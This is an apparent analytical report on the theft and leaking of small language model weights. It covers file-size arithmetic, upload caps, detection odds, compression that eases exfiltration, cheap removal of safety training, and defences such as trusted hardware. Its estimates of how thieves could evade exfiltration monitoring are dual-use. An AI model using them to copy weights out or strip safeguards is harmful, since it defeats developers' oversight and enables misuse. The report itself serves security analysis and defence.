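# Theft of small language model weights and the cheap removal of their safeguards

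## What is stolen, and why small models may be a special case

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Models differ mostly in their weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the predictions are good. The weights are stored as an ordinary file, and anyone with that file and a computer with enough memory can run the model, change it and pass it on. Weight theft means copying the file without its owner's permission. Security specialists use the word exfiltration for any unauthorized transfer of data out of its owner's systems.

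Worries about weight theft usually concern the largest models. These cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, which makes them attractive to everyone from amateur hackers to nation-states, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. A small language model takes up only a few gigabytes and can run on a consumer graphics card, so a thief needs less time to take it and less money to use it. But it can also do less, and comparable models are free to download.

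### What the developer controls and the thief escapes

Developers of open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, publish the weights for anyone to download. Developers of closed-weight models, such as Anthropic's Claude 4, keep the weights private. Users of a closed-weight model send requests over the internet to computers that the developer runs or rents, and receive only the answers. Programs do the same through an application programming interface (API). Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model by training it further on their own data, without giving them the weights. Most open-weight models don't meet the stricter label "open source", because their developers keep the training code and data private.

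After its first round of training, a model has no dependable tendency to refuse requests for help with a crime, so developers add one through safety training. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training shifts the weights towards answers that earn high ratings. Developers also devise attacks on their own models and train against those. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report*, note that human ratings can be inconsistent or incomplete, so this training gives only a rough specification of good behaviour. Safety training changes the model's weights, so the tendency to refuse is stored in the same file as the model's other abilities and has no separate protection.

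"Safeguards" is a broader term that covers safety training and everything else that limits harmful use. Most safeguards other than safety training are outside the weights. The developer uses software to screen users' requests and the model's answers, monitors accounts for suspicious patterns of requests, and can close those accounts. When somebody finds a way round the defences, the developer can fix it for every user at once. These measures work because each request passes through machines that the developer controls.

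A thief runs the stolen model on their own machine, without the developer's filters, and the developer can't monitor their use or withdraw their access. The safety training is the only safeguard that comes with the weights, and the thief can now alter those weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore treats stolen weights as posing risks much like those of open-weight models, "potentially without any of the mitigations". A developer who plans to publish weights can prepare for the risks. For example, before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI fine-tuned versions of them adversarially and reported that these did not reach its thresholds for high capability. A developer who never meant to publish may have relied instead on filters and account monitoring, which don't protect a stolen copy.

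Malicious fine-tuning is further training meant to make a model comply with harmful requests or become better at harmful tasks. It can leave the original weights unchanged. In low-rank adaptation, for instance, a person trains a small add-on file, called an adapter, that changes the model's behaviour. A stripped model is one whose safety training somebody has deliberately removed, though the people who share such models usually call them "uncensored". Tamper resistance is how well a model's safeguards survive changes to its weights.

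### What counts as small

Researchers disagree on how large a small language model can be. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, puts the range at 1 to 12 billion parameters, with some models as large as about 20 billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers quickly enough to be practical for one user. Most models below 10 billion parameters met that definition in 2025. A definition based on hardware is more useful for studying theft because it shows whether a thief can use the file without a data centre. This report therefore defines a small language model as one that runs on a phone or on a single consumer GPU, a graphics card sold for home computers, usually with 8 to 32 gigabytes of memory. Models of up to about 40 billion parameters currently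 qualify.

The arithmetic behind that figure also shows why it will not last. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. At that precision, a model with 10 billion parameters needs 20 gigabytes and one with 40 billion needs 80, which is more than any consumer card holds. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, with some loss of quality. At four bits per weight, the smaller model needs 5 gigabytes and the larger 20, which leaves room on a 24- or 32-gigabyte card for the memory the model uses while running. The limit therefore rises whenever manufacturers put more memory on their cards or engineers find a way to store weights in fewer bits without spoiling the model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* rejects a definition based on a fixed parameter count because what counts as small today may have been large a few years ago.

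Models of a given size have also become more capable. The same paper cites Microsoft's Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters and matched models of 30 billion on tests of commonsense reasoning and code generation, while running about fifteen times faster. It also cites the SmolLM2 family, with at most 1.7 billion parameters, which matched 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier. These comparisons come from advocates of small models and rest on selected benchmarks, and larger models of the same generation generally remain better. But as small models improve, a security standard that exempts models below 10 billion parameters will exempt more capable models every year.

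### Four things that are not weight theft

Downloading an open-weight model is lawful if the user follows the licence. The user can then run and retrain the model in private, as a thief could, but the developer chose to allow this and could test the model before release. Much of the evidence on what people can do with stolen weights comes from experiments on open-weight models, because researchers can obtain them. This evidence applies to stolen models only to the extent that they resemble the open-weight models tested.

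In a leak, an employee, contractor or outside tester with permitted access passes the weights on. The result for the public can be the same as in a theft, but the developer needs a different remedy. Stronger defences against outsiders do little to prevent leaks, while giving fewer people access to the weights does help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names theft and leakage as separate ways closed weights can get out. The two can overlap, as when an employee copies a file to sell it.

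Jailbreaking, which means tricking a hosted model with prompts, can get harmful answers out of the model but doesn't give the attacker its weights. It often works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one contest that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models, and Bengio and colleagues found that skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. But the attacker's conversation takes place on the developer's machines, where the developer can notice it, train against the trick and close the account. Fine-tuning through an API is harder to classify. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts how Zhan and colleagues used a closed model's fine-tuning API to remove its safety training without ever holding the weights. The altered version stayed on the developer's servers, and the developer could delete it.

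Distillation causes the most confusion. It means training a new model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher), without access to the teacher's weights. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, describes it as a cheap and efficient way to transfer skills from large models to smaller ones, and distinguishes authorised uses from adversarial ones. Developers routinely distil their own models, so the dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's.

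On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA, issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, over millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies queried the models through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, resellers that hide who is asking, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams. The agencies called distillation itself a legitimate technique but objected to the scale, the concealment and the breach of the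 developers' terms.

Nobody in that account copies a weights file. NSA, CISA and FBI advised developers to look for anomalous accounts and usage, to alter their models' answers subtly when they suspect distillation, and to share information with other providers. These measures work only when the model is running on machines the developer controls, so they would not help against a stolen copy of the weights. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled. OpenAI gives away that model's weights, so Moonshot had no need to steal them, and by the agencies' account it sought the model's answers.

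Press coverage has tended to conflate the two. Defense One reported the advisory under the headline *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), although the article describes questions put to models. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had made similar accusations in a memo. Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) said that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks to extract models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) also uses the word "steal" in its headline, but its text quotes the memo on proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are ways of asking questions. Google Cloud, looking back on 2025, distinguished the two. It had seen no direct attacks on frontier models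 from the advanced hacking groups it tracks, but it had seen customers with legitimate access try to distil its models.

A thief gets the complete original model immediately, while a distiller gets only its answers, must still pay to train a student model on them, and ends up with an approximation. According to the Washington Examiner, Kratsios said that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the American models. He also warned that distillers can leave the teacher's safeguards out of the student, so both theft and distillation can lead to a model without safety training.

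### The argument in five premises

The case for treating the theft of small models as a serious misuse risk runs as follows.

1. Small weights are easy to take.
2. A thief can run and retrain them at home.
3. Their safety training comes off cheaply.
4. Stripped copies spread, and nobody can recall them.
5. The result allows harm that would not otherwise have happened.

Any one of these five can be false even if the other four are true. A developer can guard a five-gigabyte file as closely as an enormous one, and as of December 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights of any size. A model may fit on a home graphics card but run too slowly, or lose too much quality to quantisation, to be worth using. Safety training might prove durable, though current evidence is against that. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model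 (MAIAM)* reviews several experiments and concludes that safety training is shallow and cheap to reverse once someone has the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise describes safeguards as relatively easy to remove, and the spread of released weights as irreversible. But someone who steals a model for commercial advantage has good reason to keep it private, in which case copies would not spread.

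Some routes to harm don't need all five premises. A thief can do damage by using a stripped model alone, without sharing it. A fraudster who wants a polite, persuasive email may not need to strip the model's safeguards, because safety training would not have blocked such an innocent-looking request. But every version of the argument needs the last premise, which concerns marginal risk, meaning the harm a model makes possible beyond what existing tools and models already allow.

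Small size makes that premise less likely to hold and the others more likely. A model with fewer weights is easier to copy, run, retrain and pass on, but it also tends to do less and has more free alternatives. Anyone with a home graphics card can already download an open-weight model of the same size, and anyone willing to rent a bigger machine can use a larger one. The theft matters only if the stolen model offers a criminal something that those models do not.

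## How file size changes the cost of taking a model

The claim that small weights are easy to take starts from arithmetic. Eight bits make a byte, so the size of a weights file in bytes is very nearly

file size = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8.

A model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes up 4 gigabytes, while one with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, or one terabyte. A terabyte is a realistic size for a leading closed model, since VentureBeat reported as early as 2023 that Anthropic kept Claude's weights in a "terabyte-sized file".

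A thief who has reached the file still has to move it. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, the smaller file (4 gigabytes) takes about 5 minutes and the larger one (1,000 gigabytes) about 22 hours. If the developer lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the machines that hold the weights, and the thief gets the whole allowance, the smaller file uses less than half of one day's allowance, while the larger one takes 100 days.

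The extra time gives the defender more chances to notice the transfer. If the chance of catching it is p on each day it lasts, the thief goes undetected for one day with probability 1 − p, and for T days with probability (1 − p)^T. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to estimate an attacker's chances. With p at 5%, the two cases come out as follows.

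| | 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 4 GB | 1,000 GB |
| Time at 100 megabits a second | about 5 minutes | about 22 hours |
| Time under a cap of 10 GB a day | 0.4 days | 100 days |
| Chance of finishing unseen under the cap | about 98% | about 0.6% |

For the large model, the chance of an undetected theft depends heavily on p, the chance of catching the thief on a given day. Brown and colleagues put p at only 0.1%, because they expect a careful attacker to keep activity low. At that rate, a thief who needed a hundred days to take the trillion-parameter model would still go unseen about 90% of the time. A cap gives the defender more time to notice the theft, but that helps little if nobody is looking. For the small model, p hardly matters. Even a defender with a 50% chance of catching the thief each day would miss the theft about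 three times in four.

The calculation starts after the break-in, so it doesn't measure how hard the break-in was. It also treats p as fixed, a limitation that Brown and colleagues acknowledge. A terabyte leaving at full speed is conspicuous and 4 gigabytes may not be, so a fixed p probably understates how much safer the small theft is for the thief. The calculation also ignores customers' traffic, which would use up part of the daily allowance and slow both thefts. It doesn't apply to an insider who can plug in a drive, because a terabyte also fits on a portable disk.

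### Limits on outgoing traffic

Some developers now use the size of their weights as a defence. Ryan Greenblatt set out the reasoning in 2024 in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Emails and source code are small enough for a spy to hide in ordinary traffic. Weights are huge, while a language model's answers to its users are short text. Greenblatt estimated that all the text a company's best model ever sends out would be at most a few orders of magnitude more data than its weights, and perhaps less. A developer could therefore cap outgoing data at a level that lets the answers out but keeps the weights in for a long time, even if an attacker completely controls the servers. Greenblatt, who disclaimed any expertise in security, gave about a 25% chance that the scheme could cheaply force thieves to get past the data centre's physical security, and about a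 60% chance that it would at least be a useful line of defence.

Anthropic adopted caps of this kind in May 2025. *Activating ASL3 Protections* (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's scale of precautions) says the company expected the limits to become low enough over time that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult.

A cap can't go below what customers need. Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, guessed that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model's weights are about the same size. On those figures, a thief limited only by a cap could take the weights in one day. That is a worst case, since the thief would have to take over all the outgoing traffic, and a reader of the post pointed out that somebody would surely notice if every customer's request failed for 24 hours. Rinberg and four co-authors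 then looked for ways to compress the text so that the developer could lower the cap. Compression that preserves every word increased the time needed to between five and ten days. A more experimental method, in which a small model drafts an answer and asks the large model yes-or-no questions about it, would increase it to 250 days if it worked every time, but so far it works only on some questions.

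Under the same terabyte-a-day cap, a 4-gigabyte model could be stolen in about six minutes. Shrinking the text tenfold would extend that to about an hour. In a comparable example from Rinberg, a private 100-megabyte adapter could be taken in 2.4 hours from an office that caps its outgoing data at a gigabyte a day. To make the theft of a 4-gigabyte file take a hundred days, a developer would have to cap outgoing data at 40 megabytes a day. Brown and colleagues estimate that a typical user of a text service receives about ten pages a day, and at that rate 40 megabytes would serve some 1,300 people. That would be enough for a company's internal tool, but hardly for a commercial product.

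Small models also tend to produce more text in proportion to their size, because developers build them to be cheap enough for heavy use. For this reason, Greenblatt expected upload limits to be "notably less effective or more costly" for weaker models, though he thought securing those models was probably still at least somewhat important. But the scheme requires the developer to leave a copy of a weaker model exposed, outside the protected zone, to compress the large model's answers. Greenblatt suggests using an open model or one that "isn't that concerning if stolen".

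The speed of a transfer affects the response as well as detection. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg et al., 2025) notes that a leak spread over days or weeks gives a security team the chance to step in. Rinberg later observed that catching the thief makes no difference when the whole model leaves in one operation, because the weights have already gone. If the transfer takes five minutes, an alarm that goes off after ten can help the developer find out what happened, but it can't stop the theft.

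### How much smaller the files can get

A thief can change the formula's second term, the number of bits per weight. People who quantise a model to run it usually stop at around four bits. Brown and colleagues asked how much further someone could compress the file if it did not have to run until additional training had restored it.

Their main test used Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters. They reduced it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, which they describe as 16-fold compression, although it is closer to 14-fold. They then retrained it on about a billion tokens, compared with seven trillion in its original training. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. As a control, they gave the same retraining to a model with random weights. It scored 25.6%, about the same as guessing, so the compressed file must have preserved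 most of the original model's knowledge.

Qwen2-7B, a larger model in the same family, lost more from compression. Its score fell from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per weight and to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits. It received a twentieth as much retraining as the smaller model, which may explain much of the loss, but the evidence that compression barely lowers scores still comes from one very small model.

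Brown and colleagues nevertheless suspect that larger models are easier to compress. Within one family of models, the compressed weights of the larger members stayed closer to the originals. The effect was strongest in Llama 3 70B, which they think might be compressible to 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction. But they measured only how far the weights had moved, not whether the compressed Llama could still answer questions. Small errors in the weights don't guarantee good answers, so the result is a reason for concern about large models but doesn't yet show that they would still work after this much compression.

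Compression helps a thief most when the model is large. At 1.15 bits per weight, the trillion-parameter model would shrink from 1,000 gigabytes to 144. With a 10-gigabyte daily cap and a 5% daily chance of detection, stealing it would take about two weeks instead of a hundred days, and the chance of finishing undetected would rise from 0.6% to about 48%. For the small model, the same compression would raise that chance from 98% to 99%. If 0.1 bits per weight worked, the trillion-parameter file would be 12.5 gigabytes, and the thief would succeed about 94% of the time. Small models would still be easier to move, but the difference would be too small for defenders to rely on size to protect large ones.

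### Three leaked models

The thieves discussed so far are hypothetical, but at least three developers have publicly lost control of a model's weights. File size does not seem to have hindered anyone in any of the three cases.

Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers on 24 February 2023, saying it would approve access to the weights case by case, according to CyberScoop. About a week later somebody posted the files on an anonymous message board, as *Runaway LLaMA* recounts. Hawley (2023), a US senator, wrote in a letter that the full model had appeared on a file-sharing network within days of Meta's announcement. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) names two of the versions posted, with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters. At 16 bits per weight, those come to about 14 and 130 gigabytes, which would take about 19 minutes and just under three hours to download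 at 100 megabits a second. Size became a nuisance only afterwards, when, as Analytics India Magazine reported, people tried to run what they had downloaded.

The second model, Miqu, appeared on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in late January 2024. Within days, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. In VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, Mensch describes the files as a quantised version of an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". Its name on the site indicates 70 billion parameters, which would take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The site listed three versions, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes, or roughly three to six bits per weight. Quantisation had made the files easier to share, but the leaker's employer already had the model.

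Limits on outgoing traffic would not have prevented either leak, because Meta and Mistral had sent the weights out themselves. Sella Nevo, who led a study of weight security at the American research institute RAND, made a similar point in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Nevo said that Meta had been giving LLaMA to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely" and planned to publish it anyway, and that Mistral had been lax with Miqu. Nevo did not regard either leak as a major security event. Mensch responded to the Miqu leak by suggesting on the model's download page that the leaker "might consider attribution".

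The third case comes closest to theft by an outsider. Anlatan is a small company that runs NovelAI, a subscription service for generating stories and images. In October 2022 it announced that an intruder had got into its code repositories, and copies of its image model began to circulate. In a later complaint to the code-hosting site GitHub, Anlatan wrote that it had caught the same user a second time distributing "our model and development code". One site listed a leaked model file at 4.27 gigabytes, nearly the size of the small model in the calculation above. Anybody with access could have copied it in under six minutes. NovelAI's model generates images, so the case shows what can happen to a small weights file but is not an example of a stolen language model. The public evidence about the break-in is also thin, which may be why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still reported no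 confirmed theft of weights.

### Whether moving the file is the hard part

These cases suggest an objection to the whole calculation. If somebody already has the file, or has broken into the place that holds it, whether copying takes five minutes or a day rarely determines whether the theft succeeds. The difficulty of getting access stops most thieves. An incident at Anthropic in 2026 fits this view. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at outside companies exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, then used Anthropic's models for work they had no permission to do. For about two weeks they could query Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, but nobody took its weights.

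The usual reply is that small models are easier to get at, because developers keep them in more places and protect them less. Nevo's arithmetic about insiders shows why more places mean more risk. If 50 employees can read the weights, and the developer is 98% sure of each of them, the chance that none will leak the file is 0.98^50, or about 36%. This is the same formula as the one for detection, with people in place of days. With ten such employees the chance would be about 82%, and with 200 it would be below 2%. Every customer, contractor or office that receives a copy adds people who could leak it. The formula assumes that employees act independently, which real employees don't, and 98% is Nevo's illustration, not a measurement, but it is hard to dispute that the risk grows with the number of people who have access.

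There is some evidence that developers guard their biggest models most closely. Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat in 2023 that protecting the single file with Claude's weights probably took almost half of Clinton's working time. OpenAI wrote that year that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft. Anthropic's scaling policy in force in May 2025 tied the required security to a model's capabilities, so a less capable model could fall under a lower standard. RAND's security levels are meant for frontier models.

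None of this is direct evidence about small closed models. No developer has published how many copies of such a model it keeps, or how many people can read them. Meta and Mistral were relaxed about LLaMA and Miqu because they did not think a leak would hurt them much, rather than because the models were small, and both leaks included models too large to count as small. Small models are usually less valuable, so developers will often treat them the same way, but a small model that its owner values highly may be as well defended as a large one. There may also be fewer small closed models to steal than assumed here. At the time of the Miqu leak, for example, Mistral published its smaller models and charged for access to the larger ones.

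Break-ins at AI companies do happen, however, and Nevo describes the software and hardware used for machine learning as "shockingly insecure", partly because the industry is in such a hurry. In May 2026 a group called TeamPCP stole 450 of Mistral's code repositories and threatened to leak them if nobody bought them, according to OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Mistral confirmed a breach but said that its core systems were unaffected. The stolen material reportedly consisted of source code and training data, not weights. But a model of a few gigabytes can easily be stored with a programmer's other work, where someone stealing code would get the model too. A terabyte of weights is much less likely to be stored there. Small size therefore saves a thief some minutes, but it matters more because it lets people keep copies in more places, which now include customers'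 own phones.

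## Small models shipped to phones and browsers

Some developers install closed-weight models on their customers' devices. A phone or browser running one can summarise a page or flag a scam without sending the user's data to a server. The developer sends the file to every customer whose device can run it, so a customer who wants to copy the model already has the file. As with LLaMA and Miqu, limits on outgoing traffic can't prevent the copying.

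Nevo's arithmetic about insiders applies here with much larger numbers. If only one device owner in a million is able and willing to extract the model, and the developer ships it to 10 million devices, the chance that nobody extracts it is 0.999999^10,000,000, or about 0.005%. These figures are illustrative, but a developer who ships an unprotected model to the public should probably expect a copy to get out. Customers with the same version have the same file, so one copy is enough.

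### Whether copying the file is theft

"Exfiltration" is the wrong word here because the customer has taken nothing out of the developer's systems. Copying the file also doesn't fit well with the law of theft in many countries, which usually requires depriving an owner of property, because the developer still has its weights. A trade-secret claim would be difficult too, since such laws generally protect only information that the owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and a readable file on millions of home computers is unlikely to qualify.

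Breach of licence is more plausible, because software terms often forbid users to copy the product or take it apart. But the developer has to show who agreed to which terms. Google, for example, tells people to acknowledge its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI before they use the model in its Chrome browser. *You can finally use the new Prompt API*, a developer's blog post from May 2026, points out that it's unclear whether Google would hold website visitors, web developers or everyone responsible under that policy. Copyright is another possibility, though lawyers disagree about whether it covers weights. If the developer also publishes the weights under a permissive licence, copying them from a phone probably breaks no rule.

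Whether a copy of the weights is lawful matters much more for ownership than for misuse. A developer needs a legal claim to get reposted copies taken down, or to sue a rival that builds a product on them. But licence terms are unlikely to deter a fraudster, and a lawful copy is as easy to retrain as an unlawful one.

Whether the developer can still reach the copy matters more for misuse. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that the browser checks for a new version of the model at startup and replaces the whole file when it finds one. Chrome also deletes the model if the disk gets too full or an employer's policy disables the feature. Google can therefore correct a weakness in the model's safety training wherever Chrome still manages the file, but not in a copy that somebody has moved elsewhere.

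### Gemini Nano in Chrome

Chrome manages Gemini Nano, a small closed-weight model that Google has offered in the browser since 2024. That year, users extracted the model as a 1.8-gigabyte file (approximately) and posted copies online. At 100 megabits a second, anyone could download a copy in under two and a half minutes. If theft means taking a file from its owner's systems, this doesn't count as a confirmed theft, because Google had put the file on the users' own disks.

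Google has since made the model larger and easier for websites to use. When a website or extension first calls on the model, Chrome tests the computer's graphics hardware and downloads the version that suits it. The larger versions have about 4 billion parameters and the smaller ones about 2 billion. According to Google's *The Prompt API* (2025), the computer needs 22 gigabytes of free disk space and either more than 4 gigabytes of graphics memory or 16 gigabytes of ordinary memory along with a four-core processor. Google opened the model to ordinary websites with Chrome 148 in May 2026. According to the developer's blog post, the file was then about 4 gigabytes for computers with a suitable graphics processor and just under 3 gigabytes for those without.

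Many users seem to have learned of the file only that month, when the computer scientist Alexander Hanff complained that Chrome installed it without asking. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports finding the file on a Mac. In a statement quoted in Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), Google said the model powers scam detection and tools for developers "without sending your data to the cloud". It added that Chrome removes the model when a device runs low on resources, and that in February it began giving users a setting to turn off and delete the model.

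The dispute was about consent and disk space, and Google's statement did not mention copying. Some users who had this closed model on their devices only wanted to remove it. In *Google Chrome's 4GB AI download puts Gemini Nano under the microscope*, a post for the security company Bitdefender, Constantinescu told readers that the file was not spyware but might come back if they simply deleted it.

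A copied file is still less convenient than a published model. Google also keeps the software that runs Gemini Nano closed and ships it only with official versions of Chrome. Browsers that others build from Chrome's open-source code can't use the model, according to the developer's blog post. Someone who copies the weights therefore has to find another way to run them.

### Whether Gemini Nano is an open model under another name

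Google also publishes Gemma, a family of open-weight models. If Gemini Nano were Gemma under another name, there would be almost no reason to extract it.

On phones, Google's Gemini Nano and Gemma models are now closely related. Google released Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence on 2 April 2026 (*Bring state-of-the-art agentic skills to the edge with Gemma 4*, 2026). That licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the weights. In a post for Android developers, Google described the Gemma 4 models as "the foundation for the next generation of Gemini Nano", due on devices later in the year. According to 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026), Gemini Nano 4 Fast derives from a Gemma model called E2B, and Gemini Nano 4 Full from a larger one called E4B.

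The relationship between the two families is less clear in Chrome, which was still running the third version of Gemini Nano in May 2026. A year earlier, a user had asked about it in Jax's forum thread *Will Gemma 3n be built in Chrome?* (2025). Kenji Baheux, a product manager for Chrome, replied by quoting Google's announcement that the open-weight Gemma 3n shared its architecture with the next Gemini Nano. An architecture is the arrangement of layers that the weights fit into, so two models can share one and still have entirely different weights. The developer's blog post reports that Chrome's model often calls itself Gemma when asked what it is, but these answers are poor evidence because it also answered "Gemini 1.0 Pro".

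Google then began testing Gemma 4 in the browser. In *Intent to Ship*, Bogadi (2026) proposed opening Chrome's model to every website. When the discussion of the proposal turned to future updates, Reilly Grant of the Chrome team noted that Google had just released Gemma 4 and told readers to "stay tuned". In June, PiunikaWeb (2026) found a switch for Gemma 4 in a test version of Chrome but couldn't confirm that the switch worked. Google's guide for early testers, *Built-in AI Early Preview Program*, covers using Gemma 4 with the features that Gemini Nano supports.

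These Google documents establish the connection to Gemma 4 for Android, but none of them states that the model in the released version of Chrome is built on it. *Model management in Chrome*, updated on 12 November 2026, still refers only to Gemini Nano. The sizes it gives, 2 and 4 billion parameters, would fit the two Gemma 4 models, but such round numbers are weak evidence.

Even on Android, Google can train or optimise a model further after starting from Gemma, so the weights may differ from Gemma's. On 22 May 2026 Rick Byers, writing for the group that approves new features in Chrome's engine, asked the team whether it had data on how much Gemma and Gemini Nano differ in practice. The group also wanted a fully open-source version that performed about as well, so that smaller browser makers could offer the same feature.

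The gap would matter for misuse only if it were large, because Gemma 4 is free and its licence allows retraining. Microsoft's version of the browser feature is a simpler case because it uses Phi-4-mini, whose weights Microsoft publishes.

### Apple's on-device model

Apple, by contrast, trained a closed model for its own devices instead of starting from an open-weight one. Apple (2025) describes a model of about 3 billion parameters, most of which it stores at 2 bits each. At that precision, 3 billion weights take up 750 megabytes, less than half the size of the file that Chrome users extracted in 2024. The total is somewhat higher because Apple uses 4 bits per weight for the table that turns tokens into numbers.

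Apple made the model this small by accounting for quantisation during training, then trained adapters to recover some of the lost quality. The model's score on a test of school mathematics in several languages fell by about 4.6%, while its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, rose by 1.5%. Brown and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had done much worse at a similar precision. The methods and models differ, so the comparison is rough, but Apple's result suggests that 2-bit quantisation is practical for a developer with the original training data and plenty of computing power.

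Apple is also better placed than Google to protect a model if it wants to. It designs the chips and the operating system that the model runs on, so it can rely on particular security hardware, while Chrome has to run on Windows, Mac and Linux machines from many manufacturers.

A thief would get a model whose weights Apple has not released, but it would not be much more capable than the free alternatives. In Apple's tests, human graders rated the model favourably against the open-weight Qwen-2.5-3B in every language group, and about level with Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B in English. Apple says the model "is not designed to be a chatbot for general world knowledge". It suits tasks such as summarising text and picking out names and dates. App developers can train an adapter for other tasks with Apple's toolkit, but they must retrain it each time Apple updates the model.

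### Why encryption doesn't hide a model from the device's owner

The most obvious defence is to encrypt the stored file so that only someone with the key can read it, but for years many app makers didn't. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of model extraction, describes a 2019 study of 16,500 Android apps whose researchers extracted 211 models. The makers had encrypted only 19.2% of these models and had obfuscated 39.2%, disguising the contents without fully encrypting them. A later study of three app stores found that between 34% and 76% of models, depending on the store, had no protection. One model appeared in more than 80 apps. These studies predate the spread of language models on phones, so they show how casually the industry used to treat model files, not how Google or Apple treats them now.

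Encryption works well when the person holding the device isn't supposed to have the key, as with a stolen phone. A model on a customer's device has to be protected from the device's owner, but the device must decrypt the model whenever the owner uses it. To produce each word, the processor multiplies numbers by the weights, and it needs their true values to do this correctly. Nayan and colleagues point out that however many times a developer has encrypted the model, a readable copy eventually has to be in memory. The owner controls the operating system that manages that memory. Encryption therefore raises the skill needed to copy the model but doesn't make copying impossible, and only one skilled person has to succeed.

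Some cryptographic methods let a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, so a phone could run a model without ever decrypting its weights. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that these methods increase the time and resources needed by several orders of magnitude, too much at present for real-time use of a language model. An answer that now takes a phone one second would take many minutes.

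### Keeping part of the model in protected hardware

Many processors contain a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area whose memory even the operating system can't read. A developer could decrypt the weights there, where the device's owner can't see them. But these areas have little memory and usually can't use the graphics processor, so a whole language model would run very slowly or not fit. Researchers therefore split the model, keeping a small, essential part in the TEE and running the rest at full speed outside it, in a form they hope is useless on its own.

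*TransLinkGuard* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) argues that such a defence must keep working after somebody copies the file, check that each request is authorised, resist inspection while the model runs, and barely slow the model down. It also argues that no existing method met all four requirements. Speed is often the difficulty, because every exchange of data between the TEE and the rest of the device takes time, and a model may need many exchanges for each word.

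A year later, the same lead author and colleagues presented *CoreGuard* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which uses one procedure to reduce the defence's extra computation and another, called a propagation protocol, to reduce its extra communication. They report "upper-bound security protection with negligible overhead", meaning the best protection such a defence could give, with almost no loss of speed. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of the field, says that earlier defences mostly guarded the parameters for one particular task, whereas CoreGuard is meant to guard the model's general abilities, which a thief could otherwise use as the basis for almost any other task.

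*AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers the narrower case in which the valuable part of the model is a set of adapters that the developer has trained on private data. A common defence puts all the adapters in the TEE, but the constant traffic to and from it slows the model. AegisGuard keeps only the most sensitive adapters there. To find them, it adds random noise during training and uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to rank the adapters by how much each one would help a thief. It then trims the most sensitive ones so that they need less protected memory and exchange less data.

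In Wang and colleagues' experiments, an attacker's imitation of the protected model was about 39% accurate. This was no better than when the TEE held every adapter, and about what an attacker could achieve just by asking the model questions. Compared with the best earlier methods of this type, AegisGuard cut the delay by a factor of two to three and used a quarter as much protected memory.

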